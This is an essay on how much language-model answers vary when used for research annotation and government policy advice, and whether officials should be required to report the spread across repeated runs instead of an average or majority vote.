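Which questions a model gets wrong can matter more than how many. In a simulation, Yang and Wang had three artificial annotators read patient records to find out whether a drug caused side effects. The true effect was 1.0. An annotator that was 85% accurate and made mistakes at random led to an estimate of 0.62. The other two were about 94% accurate, but one mostly missed side effects among patients on the drug, which led to an estimate of 0.37, and the other mostly missed them among patients not on the drug, which led to 1.43. The average of those two estimates is 0.90, closer to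 the truth than any of the three. Averaging estimates from two annotators that both mostly missed side effects among patients on the drug would have left the result near 0.37.

Yang and Wang then reanalysed a real trial of a literacy programme, which involved 5,494 pupils in 30 American elementary schools. In the original study, trained people had scored the children's essays, and the programme had an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Yang and Wang replaced those scores with scores from each of eight language models. The estimated effect was positive and significant with every model, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35.

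If a school authority would fund the programme for any positive effect, the choice of model makes no difference. If it requires an effect of at least 0.25, the choice of model could decide whether the programme is funded. If it requires 0.40, it would refuse funding based on any of the eight models' estimates but grant it based on the human scores. Averaging the eight estimates would not change that, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the values averaged. The human scores may be wrong, but an authority that saw only the models' estimates would have no reason to investigate.

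In another reanalysed study, on Russian state television, the choice of model changed the direction of the result. Some models' labels supported the original finding that the news credited officials with good economic developments, while others suggested that it was more likely to blame them for bad ones. Reporting the spread across models would have shown readers this disagreement, which an average would have hidden.

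### What a majority vote hides

When the answers are options instead of numbers, an ensemble usually reports the most common one. This makes the advice more repeatable but doesn't reduce the disagreement between individual runs. If a model recommends "adopt" in 60% of runs, the majority of 21 runs will be "adopt" about 83% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs about 98% of the time. An official who consulted the larger ensemble twice would almost certainly get the same answer, even though 40% of the model's runs recommend something else.

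With three options, the most common answer may not have a majority behind it. If 40% of runs recommend adopting a plan, 35% rejecting it and 25% postponing it, the ensemble would recommend adoption even though 60% of the runs advised against adopting the plan now. Averages can also mislead. If half the models recommend a carbon tax of $20 and the other half $100, the average is $60, which none of them recommended.

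A split among models can also show that a question is hard for people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labelled texts that human coders had also labelled. The models disagreed much more on the texts that had divided the humans, and most were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on those texts. A majority vote gives the same label whether the models split 13 to 0 or 7 to 6, so it discards evidence that the text or the label's definition was ambiguous. On a policy question, a split may similarly show that the recommendation depends on a value judgement, which a minister should make knowingly.

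Voting across models can discard a correct answer. In one of Riasat's gene selection tasks, the models chose 20 genes from a table, and each model gave the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the statistical reference exactly, while ChatGPT's shared only about five genes with the reference and Claude's shared none. Keeping only the genes that at least two models chose would therefore have lost about 15 of the 20 correct ones.

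### Proposals from researchers and campaigners

Researchers who use models to produce data have already proposed rules for themselves. Most of these proposals favour reporting and disclosure over combining answers.

Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should show how the result varies across defensible specifications, and disclose the full prompts as they would code and data. Readers could not have known from the data and code alone that some agents had been told to look for support.

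In *Randomness in large language models* (July 2026), Coqueret, Llull and colleagues proposed a reporting standard for economics articles and their data and code packages, with guidance for the journal editors who check the packages. They tested how random variation in a model's readings of company filings affects later statistical results. They conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as "draws from a distribution rather than as fixed measurements". Their reasoning also applies to a model's policy recommendations, since a single answer is only one draw.

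*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) gives more detailed recommendations. Researchers should report the exact model version, prompt, settings, software and date of access. They should also run each task several times, with more runs where the answers differ more, and report the variation. When someone repeats the work, the new results should fall within margins fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average, but the output need not be identical. An auditor could test a ministry's advice in the same way, even after the vendor had made exact repetition impossible.

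Another standard, GUIDE-LLM, is a checklist for research that uses language models. According to MCML (2026), a research centre in Munich, it is meant to make such studies easier to evaluate, compare and reproduce. Researchers can use it to record settings such as the number of runs, but recording that number is a weaker requirement than reporting how the runs differed.

Current practice falls well short of these proposals. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that published studies reported models and settings inconsistently. Only four papers explained how they had extracted a number or category from the model's free-text reply. When a study discards some replies, readers need that information to judge whether the exclusions skewed the result.

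The AlgorithmWatch guidelines are the closest to policy advice. Helming and Marsh would have an agency name one person responsible for how a chatbot shaped a piece of work, and another to check it. The first person varies the prompts, consults other sources, and keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed and which suggestions the team accepted. In their example, an official asks for the best approach to traffic congestion, and the chatbot recommends charging drivers, treating "best" as "most efficient" without making that choice explicit. When the official adds a concern for low-income commuters, the chatbot recommends more public transport.

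Prompt variation serves a different purpose here than in a spread. The official deliberately changes the stated concern to find options and interests that the first answer left out, so the answers ought to differ, and a count of how many favoured each option would mean little. Helming and Marsh argue that circumstances vary too much to make any single technique mandatory, but that an agency can require a named person, specific checks and a minimal record. They also warn that when several colleagues get similar answers from chatbots, the team should treat this as "shared influence", not consensus.

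### What official rules require

Some governments already require officials to deal with uncertainty or disclose their use of AI, but none of the American, British and European rules described here requires repeated runs or a reported spread.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets conditions for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The models must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A model could meet this condition by writing that the evidence is mixed, yet recommend adopting a policy in one run and rejecting it in the next. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks. They can choose whether to also ask for tools that compare a model's outputs with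 one another or with those of other models.

These conditions bind vendors through their contracts but do not govern how an adviser uses the model. They exclude national security systems, so they would not cover advice like that in the Taiwan simulation. They also expire after two years unless OMB extends them. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

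Another OMB memorandum, from April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including tests before an agency starts using it. According to ML Strategies (2025), the category covers AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing, education and credit. These examples mostly concern decisions about individuals, so it is unclear how far the category extends to advice on which law to pass. A test before deployment also cannot show how much the model's answers will vary on a question a minister asks a year later.

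The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and trying to influence how people vote, but not general policy advice to ministers.

British guidance comes closest to requiring analysts to report the spread. *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, covers all analysis that informs government decisions, and this edition added guidance on AI. Analysts must describe the limits of their work. They should also identify the main uncertainties, estimate how these could affect the result and communicate them. Someone else must check the work, and the amount of checking depends on the risk, the complexity and the novelty of the method.

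Under the same guidance, analysis should be repeatable. The Government Analysis Function accepts that methods with a random element will not give exact matches, as long as a repeated analysis gives results "as expected". Analysts who use a language model can hardly know what to expect from a second run until they have done one, so repeated runs are a natural way to meet this principle. But the guidance does not tell analysts to repeat runs, and many officials who ask a chatbot a question would not consider it analysis.

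Disclosure rules are similarly general. The Government Digital Service (GDS) tells its analysts to mention which tasks they completed with AI, so that others know how they did the work and may be able to replicate it. An analyst could satisfy that rule by stating that they used a chatbot, but nobody could replicate the work without also knowing the prompt and the model version.

### Arguments for a requirement

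Advisers have little reason to check voluntarily whether another run would reverse an answer, because a second answer that contradicts the first only makes their work harder. A requirement would make them check. Some reversals are harmless, but advisers can make that clear by stating whether the differences would change the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

Repeated runs are also cheap, even for full data analyses, and a ministry can start them all at the same time, so 20 need not take much longer than one. The staff time needed to write equivalent prompts, check them and code the answers costs more. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) gives the time and cost of repeated experiments as part of the reason few studies of models' test scores quantify uncertainty, even though the purpose of those studies is measurement. Policy staff with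 a deadline would be even less willing to do so.

The strongest argument for requiring advisers to report every run is that it limits selective reporting. An adviser who reran a prompt until it gave the desired answer would have to show the other answers too. This works only if the adviser cannot hide runs. Someone could find a favourable prompt on a private account and then use it for the official runs. An agency can make hiding runs harder by having its own system record each prompt and answer automatically, but it cannot control what advisers do on their own phones.

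### Arguments against a requirement

A narrow spread can be falsely reassuring when models share errors or habits, as the agents that analysed market data did. A minister who reads that 20 of 20 runs supported a plan may stop looking for other evidence. This is a good reason to reject a rule that treats agreement as proof, but a weak reason to hide disagreement, because a wide spread is still informative. The report can also state what the spread leaves out, as the model disclosure for the carbon tax did, and the agency can test the advice against outside evidence.

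An adviser can also game the choice of prompts. Suppose, as in the carbon tax example, wording shifts the answers with a standard deviation of $6, and the average over all reasonable wordings is $45. An adviser who wants the tax tries 20 wordings and reports only the five that give the highest answers. The reported average is then about $52, above the ministry's threshold, and the spread across wordings looks reassuringly small. To prevent this, the agency can have someone outside the team write the wordings, and finalize them before anyone sees an answer. Bertran and colleagues' proposal has the same weakness, because whoever draws up the list of defensible specifications can leave some out.

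Readers may ignore or misunderstand a range, but reporting one seems unlikely to damage their trust much. In experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range around a statistic made people see the statistic as less certain but reduced their trust in it only slightly. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. This favours reporting a range over giving a general warning that the evidence is uncertain.

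Officials may instead pay too little attention to ranges. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. When participants revised their views after seeing research results, they gave too little weight to the width of the confidence intervals. Both sets of experiments concerned conventional statistics and research, so officials may respond differently to a set of AI answers. If 70% of runs recommend a policy, for example, some officials could take that as a 70% chance that it will work. A sentence such as "nine of the 39 answers would have led to the opposite decision" is harder to overlook or misread than an interval, though a trial with officials would have to confirm that.

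Another objection is that human advisers face no such duty. A minister's political adviser doesn't have to ask ten colleagues for a second opinion or publish their replies. But government analysts do have duties of this kind, under *The AQuA Book* and, in the United States, under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which OMB reinstated in February 2025. The circular calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty in rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more. Repeating the work is also far harder for people. The football project took 20 months, while a model can attempt a question again in minutes, so it is reasonable to expect more checking of models.

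AI advice may also spread errors more widely than one adviser can, because thousands of officials consult the same few models. There is little direct evidence of this so far. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared and found that human forecasts later moved towards what the models predicted. The movement was no longer distinguishable from zero once Spiro accounted for both moving towards the truth. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are skilled forecasters who are probably less inclined than most people to defer to a chatbot.

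Delay is a more serious problem in an emergency. The runs take minutes, but preparing the prompts carefully can take a day. Britain's guidance already allows a shorter process for urgent analysis, when the need for an answer outweighs the risk of poor quality. An adviser in a crisis could at least run one prompt several times and report whether the recommendation changed.

### A duty for every question or only for major decisions

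A universal duty would be simple to state and hard to evade, but expensive. Suppose the full procedure, with several models and checked prompts, takes one person a day. A ministry that produces 2,000 AI-assisted briefs a year would need about nine full-time staff for it. Covering only the 40 most important decisions would take 40 days of work.

The expected benefit depends on how much the advice affects the decision. In the carbon tax example, using 20 answers instead of one reduced the chance of a wrong decision from 24% to about 5%. If this takes a day of staff time costing $500, it is worthwhile when a wrong decision would cost more than about $2,600. Few ministerial decisions have such low stakes. But this assumes that the AI's answer settles the decision, and most briefs only add to other evidence. If the answer is decisive one time in 100, the break-even point rises to about $260,000.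 The calculation also assumes that the average of the models is right, so shared errors would raise the break-even point further.

A duty limited to high-stakes advice needs a test for what counts as high-stakes. Sensible criteria are the harm a wrong choice would do, how hard it would be to reverse and how it would affect people's rights. Officials can assess these before they consult a model, but they cannot tell in advance whether the answers will fall close to a threshold. A short check of five independent answers can help. If 24% of answers give the minority option, the check will reveal some disagreement about 75% of the time. If only 10% do, it will miss the disagreement in 59% of cases. The check therefore usually catches the most unstable advice, but five matching answers do not show that the advice is stable.

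If a duty covers only major decisions, officials could avoid it by classifying a decision as minor. A chatbot may also influence a major decision well before anyone has classified it, for example by suggesting the shortlist from which a minister later chooses. Both problems are reasons to give the three duties different scopes. Keeping prompts, answers and model versions takes little work once an agency's system does it automatically, so that duty can cover all advice that affects the choice of options. An auditor can then reconstruct how a shortlist arose. Reporting a spread takes more staff time, so that duty fits decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, and those where the short check shows disagreement.

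The case for requiring ensembles is weaker. Averaging answers or taking a majority vote helps when models err in different directions, but it can also hide the best answer or a real conflict of values, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which has happened. An agency that chooses to combine answers should therefore give the decision-maker the separate answers too. Vendors would only have to identify the exact model version behind each answer and give notice before changing it, because advisers can't supply that information.
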